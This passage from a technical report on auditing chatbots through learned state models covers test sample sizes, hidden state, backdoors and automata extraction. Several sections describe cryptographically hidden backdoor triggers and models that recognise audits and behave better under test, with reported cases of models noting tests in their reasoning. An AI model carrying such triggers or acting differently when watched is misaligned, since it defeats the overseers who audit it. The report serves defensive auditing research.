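new runs. An error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and 5,000 runs give an error of about 1.9 points. The bound holds even if the learned model is wrong, because it depends only on counting. With it, the auditor can report that users who follow this strategy succeed at about the measured rate.

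The claim that no other strategy does better is much harder to support because it depends on the learned model having converged. Shijubo and colleagues prove that the model converges if the random tests keep sampling every part of the system, but their proof, like the one for L*_MDP, gives no bound on how long this takes. They suggest that a low probability after "a sufficiently long time" means that the system is working well, but they don't specify how long that is.

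### Testing against stated probabilities

Some testing theories provide ways to check whether a system conforms to a specification that already contains probabilities. In *Ioco Theory for Probabilistic Automata* (2015), Marcus Gerhold and Mariëlle Stoelinga give each test two verdicts, and the system must pass both. It fails the first if it ever produces an output that the specification does not allow. For the second, the tester repeats the test *m* times and checks whether the observed frequencies are plausible under the specification at significance level α.

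An auditor can use a learned hypothesis as the specification, but has to choose α with the number of tests in mind. If each of 135 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a correct bot, the bot will fail at least one 99.9% of the time. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the auditor could set α to 0.05/135, or about 0.04%, for each test. Each test would then need more repetitions to find real faults.

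Gerhold and Stoelinga also proved that their framework is complete, in the sense that a large enough sample will reveal any deviation, to whatever precision the tester chooses. This is weaker than *m*-completeness, because no finite sample can rule out that a disclosure rate that appears to be 2% is really 2.0001%.

A finite set of sequences would be enough if the auditor knew the exact probabilities. Tappler and colleagues show that two MDPs with at most *n* states behave identically if they agree on all sequences of up to *n*² + 1 inputs. For five states, that means conversations of up to 26 messages. With three possible inputs, there are about 2.5 trillion input sequences of length 26 alone. If the probabilities are estimated, small differences could go undetected even after the auditor tested all of these sequences. For a finite test, the auditor must also specify the smallest difference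 that matters.

### What the visits cost

If the auditor makes one request per visit to the right state, the chance of missing the bank bot's 2% fault in *N* visits is 0.98^*N*, which falls below 5% at *N* = 149. For a fault that occurs once in a thousand requests, the auditor would need 2,995 visits.

An auditor who doesn't know where the fault is has to test many sequences. With three inputs there are 27 sequences of three messages, and running each one 149 times takes 4,023 sessions. Doing the same for the 729 sequences of six messages takes 108,621 sessions. At the earlier rate of 135 sessions an hour, the first audit would take about 30 hours and the second more than a month.

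If none of the 4,023 sessions shows a violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that every three-message sequence breaks the rule less than 2% of the time. This needs no correction for the number of sequences, because if the claim is false, at least one sequence breaks the rule 2% of the time or more, and the chance that all 149 of its runs pass is at most 5%. Finding every faulty sequence with the same confidence takes more runs, since any one of up to 27 could be missed. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes 312 runs of each sequence, or 8,424 in total.

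Neither audit guarantees anything about longer conversations. The W-method could cover conversations of any length only because the bot's states matched those of the hypothesis exactly. When the match is only approximate, small undetected differences can add up over a long conversation.

Telling two states apart can take many more visits than seeing a fault once. Suppose the bot discloses details 1% of the time in one state and 2% in another, and the auditor's threshold for an unsafe state lies between them. For a conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of visits to each state is about

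(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The frequency test in L*_MDP is much more conservative. At α = 0.05, it needs about 74,000 visits to each state before an observed difference of one percentage point counts as significant. One reason is that its formula must hold for all rates, including those near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. For rare violations, an auditor would do better with a test designed for small proportions.

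These figures are for visits, and not every conversation reaches the intended state. If a history requires five particular replies, each with a probability of 0.6, only about 8% of attempts will produce it. The 149 visits then take about 1,900 attempts, and the 2,300 visits about 30,000. With ten such replies, the success rate drops to 0.6%. The states that appear only late in a conversation, where testers have seen safeguards weaken, are therefore likely to be among those that take the most attempts to examine.

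### Machines that are hard to learn from samples

A better algorithm could reduce some of these requirements, but probably not for every machine. In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues proved that learning the distribution of strings that a probabilistic automaton generates is at least as hard as the noisy parity problem. Cryptographers generally assume that problem has no fast solution.

In one version of the problem, a machine writes 40 random bits and then one more. The last bit shows whether a secret subset of the 40 contains an odd number of ones, except that the machine flips this answer 10% of the time. About 80 states are enough, because the machine only has to track its position and whether the count so far is odd or even. But there are about a trillion possible subsets, and the last bit looks like a coin toss to anyone who overlooks even one of the secret bits.

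The hardness result assumes that the learner receives independent random samples and cannot choose the bits. If it could choose them, the problem would be easy. The learner could send 40 zeros, then change one bit at a time and check whether the most common answer changes. Running each of the 41 sequences 15 times (615 runs in total) would reveal the secret subset with a probability above 99%.

A chatbot auditor is somewhere between these two cases, controlling the messages but not the replies. If the secret depends on the messages, the auditor can find it by changing them one at a time. If it depends on incidental details of the replies, such as whether the bot opens with "Hello" or "Hi", the auditor can only wait for the right combinations to occur. In that case, the hardness result applies to active learning as well.

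Results that avoid this obstacle need stronger assumptions. Tappler and colleagues cite an algorithm by Wen-Guey Tzeng that learns Markov chains by asking for the exact probability of a string, which a chat window doesn't show. In 2004, Alexander Clark and Franck Thollard proved that random samples are enough for efficient learning if, among other conditions, any two states differ by at least some minimum amount in the probability of some continuation. In the parity machine, that difference can be as small as about 1.5 in a trillion. An auditor who relies on such a minimum should state it in the certificate.

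Some questions about the parity machine are easy, though. If a last bit of 1 meant that the bot disclosed account details, a few hundred conversations would show that it does so about half the time. Predicting which conversations end that way would be hard.

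## What if part of the chatbot's state never shows in its replies?

L*_MDP assumes that anyone who knows the model and has read the conversation can name the current state. This is true for a language model on its own. It computes a probability for every possible next token from its hidden instructions and the conversation so far, and keeps nothing else between messages. The auditor can't see the instructions, but they are the same in every session. The full transcript can therefore serve as the state, because two sessions with the same transcript have the same probabilities for the next reply.

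A deployed chatbot usually has parts besides the language model, and the auditor usually reduces the transcript to a few labels. Either can hide part of the state.

### Where hidden state comes from

Suppose the bank bot sometimes refuses with "I can't share that" and sometimes with "I can't share that yet". Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so the word "yet" might make a later disclosure more likely. The mapper labels both replies "refuse", so the same abstract trace leads to two different states. The auditor caused this problem by giving both replies one label and can fix it by splitting the label, as Tomte splits inputs, but must first notice that the wording matters.

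Other sources are outside the auditor's control. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the chat window may not show it. This text only adds randomness if the chatbot deletes it before the next message, but it can influence every later reply if it stays in the context. The table lists the main sources and which assumptions of the earlier methods each can break.

| Source | What it can hide | Assumption it breaks |
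|---|---|---|
| the auditor's labels | differences between replies with the same label | one state per trace |
| unseen reasoning | conclusions that stay in the context | one state per trace |
| retrieved documents | passages in the context, or edits to the collection | one state per trace, or the reset |
| tools | results the bot never quotes, or changes to a database | one state per trace, or the reset |
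| model routing | which of several models is replying | one state per trace, or the reset |
| memory across sessions | notes from earlier conversations | the reset |
| dates, and notes with no size limit | situations that never recur | a finite number of states |

A silent update to the chatbot during the audit would also break the reset.

A small hidden choice, such as which model handles a session, can distort estimates of disclosure risk. Suppose the bank sends each new session at random to one of two models, a strict one and a lax one. After two protests without an identity check, the strict model never discloses account details, and the lax model does so in response to 4% of requests. Across all sessions, the first such request leads to a disclosure 2% of the time, as in the previous section, but later requests go to the same model, so their outcomes are not independent of the first.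 With a constant 2% rate, 35 requests in one session would lead to at least one disclosure 51% of the time. With the two models, the figure is 38%, and it can never exceed 50%, because the strict model handles half of all sessions.

The problem is worse if the bank assigns a model to each account instead of each session. An auditor who makes the 149 visits from the previous section on a single account expects a 5% chance of missing the fault. The real chance is about 50%, because the account may be assigned to the strict model, and more visits would barely reduce it. Opening a new account for each visit brings the chance back to 5%.

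Hidden state can also make the number of observable states infinite. Each refusal is slight evidence that the session is with the strict model. After two protests and *n* refused requests, the chance of a disclosure on the next request is

4% × 0.96^*n* / (1 + 0.96^*n*).

This value is different for every *n*. Tappler and colleagues define states so that histories with different predictions belong to different states, so a bot with only two hidden models needs infinitely many states. A learner with limited data would merge most of these states, but with more data it would keep finding new ones.

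### A finite bound that nobody can use

If the number of states were known to be finite, the auditor could in principle use it as the bound *m* for a complete test suite. A bare language model does have a finite number of states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain, a state model that moves at random without inputs, with on the order of *V*^*K* states.

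The model's next token depends only on the tokens in its window, so the proof treats each possible content of the window as a state. Adding a token leads to another state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. There are *V* windows with one token, *V*² with two, and so on up to *V*^*K* with *K*. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, this makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with this vocabulary and window size on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, then found its complete transition table by giving it every possible window.

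By one estimate, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has about 10^9628 states and 10^9632 possible transitions. A W-method suite for that many states and three inputs would contain so many conversations that the number of digits in the total would itself have more than 9,600 digits. Newer models have much longer context windows, which makes the bound even larger.

Most of these windows contain gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) concedes that *V*^*K* "appears prohibitively large" and points out that only a few words can sensibly follow a word like "cat". But even if only ten tokens could follow each token, a 2,048-token window would have about 10^2048 possible contents. An auditor also can't ignore the gibberish, because attackers can send it.

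The bound doesn't cover the chatbot's other parts either. A database or a file of notes adds its own states, and some chatbots replace old messages with a summary that the user never sees.

### Counting dimensions instead of states

The routed bank bot has infinitely many states, but the predictions in every state are a mixture of the strict model's and the lax model's. We can use this by arranging the predictions in a table with a row for every history and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of that future after that history. Automata theorists call this table a Hankel matrix, and the observation table of L* is a small piece of its deterministic counterpart.

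A whole row contains everything the history implies about the future, so the row itself can serve as the state. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed this idea in 2001 and called it predictive state. It uses only what a tester can observe and requires no guess about the system's internals.

Here are four rows of the table for the routed bot. All the histories begin with two protests, and both futures consist of further requests.

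| History after *pp* | Chance that the model is lax | Next request discloses | Next two both disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 2.00% | 0.080% |
| one refused request | 49% | 1.96% | 0.078% |
| 35 refused requests | 19% | 0.77% | 0.031% |
| one disclosure | 100% | 4.00% | 0.160% |

The rows are all different, but two are enough to calculate the rest. For example, the second row is 1.02 times the first minus 0.02 times the last: 1.02 × 2.00% − 0.02 × 4.00% = 1.96%. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be calculated in this way. This table has rank two, although it has infinitely many different rows.

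The last column also suggests a test for hidden state. If every request had an independent 2% chance of disclosure, two in a row would both disclose 0.04% of the time. The true figure is 0.08%, because a first disclosure shows that the lax model is answering, which makes a second more likely. An auditor who finds that violations cluster in certain sessions or accounts therefore has good reason to suspect hidden state.

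The routed bot is a simple hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random and produces an observation at each step, and the tester sees only the observations. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* that *S* hidden states give a rank of at most *S*. A history can only change how likely each hidden state is, so every row is a mixture of the same *S* rows. The rank can be much lower than *S*.

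The probability of any series of observations then follows from repeated multiplication:

Pr(*x*₁ … *x_T*) = **1** · *A*(*x_T*) ⋯ *A*(*x*₁) · *μ*.

Here *μ* lists the starting probabilities of the hidden states, *A*(*x*) is a matrix that updates them after observation *x*, and multiplying by **1** adds up the result. For the bank bot after two protests, *μ* gives each model a probability of ½. A refusal multiplies the strict model's share by 1 and the lax model's by 0.96, and a disclosure multiplies them by 0 and 0.04. A refusal followed by a disclosure therefore has probability ½ × 1 × 0 + ½ × 0.96 × 0.04 = 1.92%.

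### Learning a system with hidden states

A learner can't see the hidden states, but it can look for a few histories such that every other row is a weighted sum of theirs. These histories correspond to the upper rows in L*, except that L* requires a new row to be identical to an upper row. The learner stores the weights and can then follow any conversation by updating them after each observation. Kakade and colleagues describe their algorithms as generalisations of L*.

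Kakade and colleagues consider two kinds of access. In the easier case, the learner names a history and a future and receives the exact probability of that future. It can then learn any distribution of rank *r* over sequences of length *T* in time polynomial in *r*, *T* and the required accuracy. In the harder case, the learner names a history and receives one random continuation. Their algorithm for this case also requires the distribution to have a property they call fidelity, and the running time grows as the fidelity shrinks. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and they left open whether any algorithm could learn those efficiently.

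*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an algorithm that learns any low-rank distribution from a polynomial number of random continuations, without the fidelity condition. Small errors in the weights multiply at every step, so they can grow exponentially over a long sequence. The algorithm prevents this by solving an optimisation problem after each step to correct the weights.

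Unlike L*_MDP, this gives a bound on the finished model's error, measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An auditor could treat a whole conversation as one random sequence, with the customer's messages drawn from the usage distribution. If the learned distribution is within 0.01 of the true one, its probability of a violation is wrong by at most one percentage point. As with Angluin's sampling method, the model could still miss a violation that occurs in fewer than 1% of conversations, and the bound covers only the declared usage.

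The theorems also require that the learner be able to choose the whole history, including the system's earlier outputs, but in a chat window the auditor writes only the customer's half of the conversation. To continue from a history with five particular replies, the auditor has to keep trying until the bot happens to give them, which took about 12 attempts each time in the earlier example. Many developer interfaces accept a complete conversation written by the caller, including the bot's side. This gives the auditor the right kind of access to a bare model, but usually not to the deployed bot with its router, tools and memory.

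### Do real language models have low rank?

Low rank in this sense describes language models poorly. A future that is plausible after one history has practically no chance after another, so the rows of the table hardly overlap, and none is a weighted sum of the others. An auditor who sorts replies into four classes gets a much smaller table in which rows do overlap. Its rank could be low, but the auditor would have to measure it for each chatbot.

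The situation is different if the table contains logarithms of the token probabilities, adjusted to average zero over the vocabulary at each position. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, call the rank of this table the logit rank. They prove that a model has logit rank at most *d* exactly when a simple machine can reproduce it. The machine keeps a list of *d* numbers, each new token changes the list through a fixed matrix, and softmax turns the result into next-token probabilities.

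The experiments covered five small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. For OLMo-7b, one experiment used about 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia text to measure how well tables of lower rank could approximate the full one. The importance of each further dimension fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 0.54. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives a fixed accuracy no matter how large the table becomes, but below 0.5 the required rank grows in proportion to the table, which is unworkable when the table includes every possible history. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.37, so the structure comes from training.

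The margin above the threshold is narrow, and the beginnings were at most 200 characters long, much shorter than a long conversation with a customer. The measurements also cover only bare models, where every token is visible. If a chatbot's reasoning is hidden, the probabilities of its visible replies are averages over all the reasoning it might have written, and averaging can make the logit rank no longer low.

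Low logit rank alone does not make a model easy to learn from random samples, because even a logit rank of two is enough to express the noisy parity problem. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for a learner that can submit any sequence of tokens and receive the log-probabilities of every possible next token. The algorithm's guarantee also covers models whose logit rank is only approximately low, and Golowich and colleagues call it the first such guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models. A simplified version of the algorithm learned a very small story-writing model well enough to produce readable sentences.

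The theorem is still far from applying to real models. For OLMo2-1b, the average error of a rank-*d* approximation fell roughly as 1/*d*^0.1, so halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. The guarantee is meaningful only if the error is below about 1/*d*^9.5, divided further by high powers of the vocabulary size and the text length. Even for a model of exactly rank 100, with 100,000 tokens, texts of 100 tokens and an error of 10%, the bound on the number of queries is about 10^43, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case figure, and practical versions could need far fewer queries, but the proof would not cover them.

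Nor does a chat window show log-probabilities. In theory the learner could estimate them by sampling the next token many times. If *λ* is the largest adjusted log-probability, positive or negative, the number of samples for each position is on the order of

*e*^(2*λ*) × *V* × ln(*V*/δ) / ε².

For 100,000 tokens, with *λ* = 10, an error of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7 × 10^16 samples for a single position. The number is so large because the learner has to keep sampling until the rarest tokens appear.

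### Triggers that no questioner can find

The secret opening series described earlier has a million possible combinations, so finding it would take a lot of testing, but it could be done. Cryptography can make a secret like this much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when an application contains a certain signal.

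The signal in this construction is a digital signature. The model checks for valid signatures, which only someone with the secret key can create. The company can therefore sell customers a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if they can put any questions they like to both models. Someone who has seen several working signals still can't make a new one, so blocking the known ones does not remove the backdoor.

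If guessing a valid signature takes 2^128 attempts, a tester making a billion attempts per second would need about 10^22 years. No learning algorithm or test suite can reduce the number of attempts, because the cryptography determines it regardless of how the tester chooses queries.

The result is about models that sort inputs into two classes, but the argument does not depend on what the model does when no signature is present. A chatbot whose software checks incoming messages for a signature could hide a violation just as well. An auditor with only a chat window therefore cannot certify that there are no violations without assuming that neither the developer nor its suppliers planted such a trigger. A claim about how often violations occur in ordinary use would still hold, since customers would practically never send a valid signature by accident.

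### When the bot recognises the audit

A more ordinary problem arises if the bot behaves better when it is being tested, as some cars have. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

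A language model may behave differently during a test without being programmed to, because it may pick up from the text that it is being tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research have all reported models that wrote in their reasoning that a situation was probably a test. Such remarks don't prove that a model would have acted differently with a real customer, but they mean an auditor can't assume it would have acted the same.

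A bot can recognize an audit even though, as noted earlier, the transcript fixes the probabilities of its next reply. If it relies only on the text, it would treat a customer who sent the same messages the same way, but customers send different messages. Active learning is especially easy to recognize because it produces conversations that no customer would have. It sends the same few wordings in strange orders, protests five times in a row without giving a reason, and repeats this in thousands of sessions on new accounts. The model it infers may be correct only for such conversations.

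Suppose the bank bot's 2% fault never appears when the bot recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's sessions, the auditor sees a fault rate of 0.2% and has a 74% chance of missing the fault in 149 visits. If it recognises every session, the auditor never sees the fault, regardless of the number of visits. The calculated ε and δ are still correct for the auditor's conversations, but they don't apply to the customers'.

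More natural wording, varied timing and older accounts can make an audit harder to recognize, but the auditor can't measure how well they work from the replies alone. Comparing the audit with real conversations would help, as a similar comparison did with the cars. If customers who protest twice receive account details more often than the auditor does, something about the audit differs from real use. The auditor needs the bank's records to make this comparison.

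### What deeper access restores

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires access to a system's internals and to information about how its developers built it, in addition to black-box access. For state models, how much this additional access helps depends on which assumption has failed.

Logs can restore the assumption that each trace leads to one state. If the bank's log names the model that handled each session, the auditor can add that name to the trace. The routed bot then has a small, finite number of states again, and the auditor can see when an account is tied to one model. Finding the fault takes no fewer sessions, since half of them still go to the strict model. But with visible states, methods such as Brázdil and colleagues' can put an upper bound on the worst case, which was impossible from the chat window alone. Logging retrieved passages, tool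 results and stored notes helps in the same way, although logging everything may produce so many distinct situations that the auditor has to group them again.

The bank could handle the reset by providing a test copy of the whole system that restores its database and memory to a saved state before each session. The auditor would have to trust, or check, that the copy matches the system customers use.

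If the interface accepts fixed transcripts, an auditor can submit the whole history at once instead of waiting for the chatbot to give the right replies. Each visit then takes one attempt, rather than the 12 or so in the earlier example. This measures the disclosure rate after that history, but not the chance that a customer ever reaches it, which needs a separate estimate. Replaying real customers' transcripts also makes the test harder to recognise, at least until the auditor adds a new message.

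An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate the probability of a particular reply instead of waiting for it to appear. A reply with a probability of one in a million needs about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but calculating its probability takes a single run through its tokens. However, a disclosure can be worded in many ways, so adding up the probabilities of the wordings the auditor thinks of gives only a lower bound on the probability of disclosure. If the bot reasons before it replies, the calculation also has to cover all the reasoning it might have written.

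Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors for two simple types of model that stay hidden even from someone who has the complete weights and training data. The company runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

A more recent result limits this pessimism. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without, labelled accordingly. The model has to learn from these examples the rule that separates the two groups. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install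 it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was a random key that made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem is to solve.

This helps a bank that already has messages that set off the fault, for example from an investigation after an attack. It helps much less in a routine audit, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and access to the weights does not supply them. The proof also doesn't apply to triggers that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used in training.

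Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself in those cases. A company could prove that it carried out the agreed procedure using random numbers from the customer or from a source neither side controls. The proof would require considerably more computation than the training alone. It would also suit only a company that provides computing power for a procedure agreed in advance. They leave open how to check a supplier that also designs the training, as the developers of today's chatbots do.

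## What have people learned by inferring state models from language models and chatbots?

Researchers have learned useful state models from language models and from the agents built on them, although random replies, hidden state and planted triggers all limit what an auditor can prove. Some query a bare language model for its next-token probabilities and run a version of L* on the results, an approach that stays closest to the original algorithm and its guarantees. Others build a state model from conversations with an agent or from logs of its work, which is closest to what a real audit would involve.

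### Learning from next-token probabilities

Franz Mayr, Sergio Yovine and colleagues in Uruguay have adapted L* to language models in a series of papers. Their learner submits a text and receives the probability of every possible next symbol, including the end of the text. It uses these probabilities to infer a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), in which each state has one set of next-symbol probabilities and each symbol leads to one next state. A PDFA has no separate inputs and outputs, because the learner can write the whole text itself, including the parts a chatbot would normally write.

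Two lists of probabilities rarely match exactly, so the learner needs a rule for when they are close enough. L*_MDP uses a tolerance, under which a history can match two others that don't match each other. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two lists belong to the same class if each symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both. Every list then belongs to exactly one class, and lists in the same class differ by at most 1/κ for any symbol. On randomly generated automata, this learner was orders of magnitude more efficient than one that used a tolerance.

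Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, let the user choose other classes too. If *L*(*u*) is the list of next-symbol probabilities after text *u*, two texts *u* and *u′* are equivalent when

*L*(*uw*) and *L*(*u′w*) are in the same class for every continuation *w*.

This relation is a congruence, so equivalent texts remain equivalent when the same symbol is added to each. Each set of equivalent texts can therefore be a state with one successor for each symbol, as in the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The number of states depends on the chosen classes. One five-state example keeps all its states with κ = 2, but needs only four if only the ranking of the symbols matters, and three if only the most likely symbol does.

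A poor choice of classes can leave the fault that a safety audit is looking for out of the model. The random bank bot never discloses account details to an unverified customer who has protested less than twice, but does so in 2% of requests after two protests. With κ = 10, both rates fall into the interval from 0 to 10%, so no continuation separates the histories before and after the second protest. The smallest correct model then has two states, "unverified" and "verified", and even Angluin's teacher would confirm it. The auditor needs κ = 50 or more to see the fault. But κ = 50 also puts rates of 1.99% and 2.01% into different classes, so finer intervals can add many states with no important differences between them.

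For equivalence queries, Mayr and colleagues use Angluin's random sampling with the sample sizes given earlier. An "error" here means a wrong class, so the error bound does not cover differences within a class. With κ = 10, a disclosure rate just under 10% counts as equal to zero, although ten requests at that rate produce at least one disclosure almost 65% of the time.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, prove that a version of L* with such classes always finishes if there are finitely many sets of equivalent texts. Using a tolerance does not guarantee this. Their counterexample is a model that writes only the letter *a* and has a 40% probability of continuing after some lengths and a 60% probability after all others. A one-state automaton that always has a 50% probability of continuing matches it within a tolerance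 of 15 percentage points. But if the gaps between the 40% lengths keep growing, infinitely many texts differ from one another by more than the tolerance, and a learner that gave each its own state would never finish. A bare language model meets the condition for finishing, but the bound on its number of states is too large to be useful in practice.

### What the automata showed about GPT-2

In *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (2024), Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They kept the alphabet small by using a second automaton to restrict what GPT-2 could write. In one case study, GPT-2 had to complete "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the researchers kept only the two most likely. They did this with two settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

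| Tokenizer setting | The man was trained in | The woman was trained in |
|---|---|---|
| space before each word | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | medicine 65%, business 35% |
| no space | art 72%, math 28% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

With a space before it, "medicine" is a single token. Without the space, GPT-2 generates "med", "ic" and "ine", and the learner multiplies the three probabilities. The results differ between men and women in both cases, but the space affects them more than sex does. The tokenizer is part of the mapper here, and an auditor who tested only one case would have reported a bias without knowing that it depends on whether the space is included.

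In the other case study, GPT-2 wrote numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers drew 10,000 numbers each from GPT-2 and the learned automaton. When the alphabet consisted of the ten digits, standard statistical tests found no significant difference. When it consisted of all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the automaton passed a comparison that sorted the numbers into ten bins but clearly failed one with 20. An auditor who relies on such a comparison should therefore report the number of bins. The researchers also limited learning to 30 seconds for the digits and 300 seconds for the tokens, and when a learner stops because time has run out, there is no bound on its error.

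None of this works through a chat window, which doesn't show next-token probabilities. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) adapts L# to query the probability of a whole text instead, but a chat window doesn't show that either. Multiplying token probabilities also gives only the probability of a fixed wording such as "medicine", not of a label such as "refuse" that covers many wordings.

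### Learning what a model can write at all

Some safety questions are about what a model can ever write, however unlikely. They make sense when the deployment drops the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some texts impossible. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, study how to learn the set of possible texts. Their learning algorithm can check whether the model could write a given text and can have the model continue a given beginning. For each generated text, it also receives the symbols that could have come next at every point.

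The learner needs that extra information because examples of possible texts can't rule anything out. Strings of ones, for example, could come from a model that can write only ones or from one that can also write zeros. The learner can tell these apart if it is also shown that a zero was impossible at every point.

If a finite automaton can describe the set of possible texts, the algorithm of Bhattamishra and colleagues learns an approximately correct one in polynomial time. They also prove that learning from random examples alone remains as hard as breaking standard cryptography, and that for some automata, asking only about given texts takes more than polynomial time.

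They tested the algorithm on Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, which they had trained on 11 artificial languages with known rules. One rule concerned whether the number of ones was odd or even. When a Transformer had learned its rule imperfectly, they used the extracted automaton to find texts on which the Transformer departed from the rule. An auditor would like to find a chatbot's faults in the same way. However, the guarantee weights each text by how often the model writes it, so a violation that occurs once in a million texts can remain undetected. The algorithm also needs information about which next tokens are possible, which an outsider usually cannot see.

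A simpler approach is to treat the network as a black box and test it. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023), by Edi Muškardin, Martin Tappler and Bernhard Aichernig, describes one such method, which won a competition for extracting simple models from neural networks. But unlike a chatbot, a network trained on a formal language has a small alphabet from the start.

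### Exploring customer-service agents through chat

Lin and colleagues' tool, AgentEval, only resets the agent and sends it messages, without using probabilities or L*. They tried it on four simulated customer-service agents, for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, from a public benchmark called τ³-bench. All four ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash, a language model from 2026.

AgentEval first explores the agent in 12 sessions of up to six turns, or 16 sessions of up to ten turns for the bank, which offers more services. In the first session, a language model playing the customer asks what the agent can do. It then completes two ordinary tasks, such as changing a booking, and repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. In the remaining sessions, it tests behaviour that barely appears in the transcripts so far.

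A language model then reads all the transcripts and writes the alphabet by labelling every customer message and every reply. Replies that differ only in wording get the same label. AgentEval turns each reply label, such as "request confirmation", into a node of a graph and draws an edge between the nodes of consecutive replies. The edge records what the customer did between the two replies. The graphs for the airline, the shop and the telephone company averaged about 30 to 43 nodes, and the bank's averaged about 96.

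Such a graph is a weaker model than a Mealy machine because its nodes depend only on the last reply. In the graph of the report's simple bank bot, one protest and two protests would both lead to the node "apologise". An edge from there to "disclose" would not reveal the fault, because a verified customer may protest and then ask for account details. The graph can also suggest impossible conversations, such as a disclosure after a single protest.

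AgentEval uses the graph only to choose what to test, and a separate language model judges each test from the transcript. AgentEval generates up to 50 functional tests, which repeat tasks the agent has completed before, and up to 50 boundary tests, which target points where the agent should check something before continuing. For each boundary test, it takes the next node in turn, leads a new conversation to that node, and then has the customer do something wrong, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked.

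Lin and colleagues scored the tool by giving another language model the agents' source code and a list of 145 documented behaviours. Averaged over five repetitions, the functional tests covered 95% of the listed behaviours for the airline and the shop, 87% for the telephone company and 72% for the bank. Exploring an agent, writing the tests and running them took less than two hours for each kind of test, which is short enough for an outside auditor to repeat the process for every new version of a chatbot.

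### Why the number of boundaries is not a coverage rate

The boundary tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries per agent. Nobody has listed all the boundaries the agents have, so we can't tell what fraction of them the tests covered.

AgentEval wrote at most 50 boundary tests per agent, which also limited its count to 50 boundaries. The bank's graph, with 96 nodes, was more than twice as large as any of the others, yet its count was 42.4, lower than the airline's 46.0. With only 50 tests, nearly half of the bank's nodes could not have a test of their own.

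Coverage is easier to measure for older task-based chatbots. In tools such as Google's Dialogflow, a developer lists the requests that the bot should recognise and often the order of the steps that follow. A program can extract a state model from these definitions, and a tester can report the share of requests or steps that the tests have exercised. Lin and colleagues use a list of 145 documented behaviours in the same way for their functional tests. But such lists leave out unintended behaviour. A test suite could cover every item and still miss that the bank bot gives in after two protests, because no developer would have listed that.

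Repeated runs could at least provide a rough estimate of the total number of boundaries. If two independent runs each covered 40 boundaries, and 20 of those were the same, the agent would have about 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The estimate is too low if some boundaries are harder to reach than others, as those late in a conversation probably are.

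Lin and colleagues also compared AgentEval with three simpler ways to choose boundary tests. The last column of the table shows the total number of test runs, across all four agents, in which people confirmed a real fault.

| What guided the tests | Boundaries: airline | Shop | Telephone | Bank | Runs with confirmed faults, per repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transcripts only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
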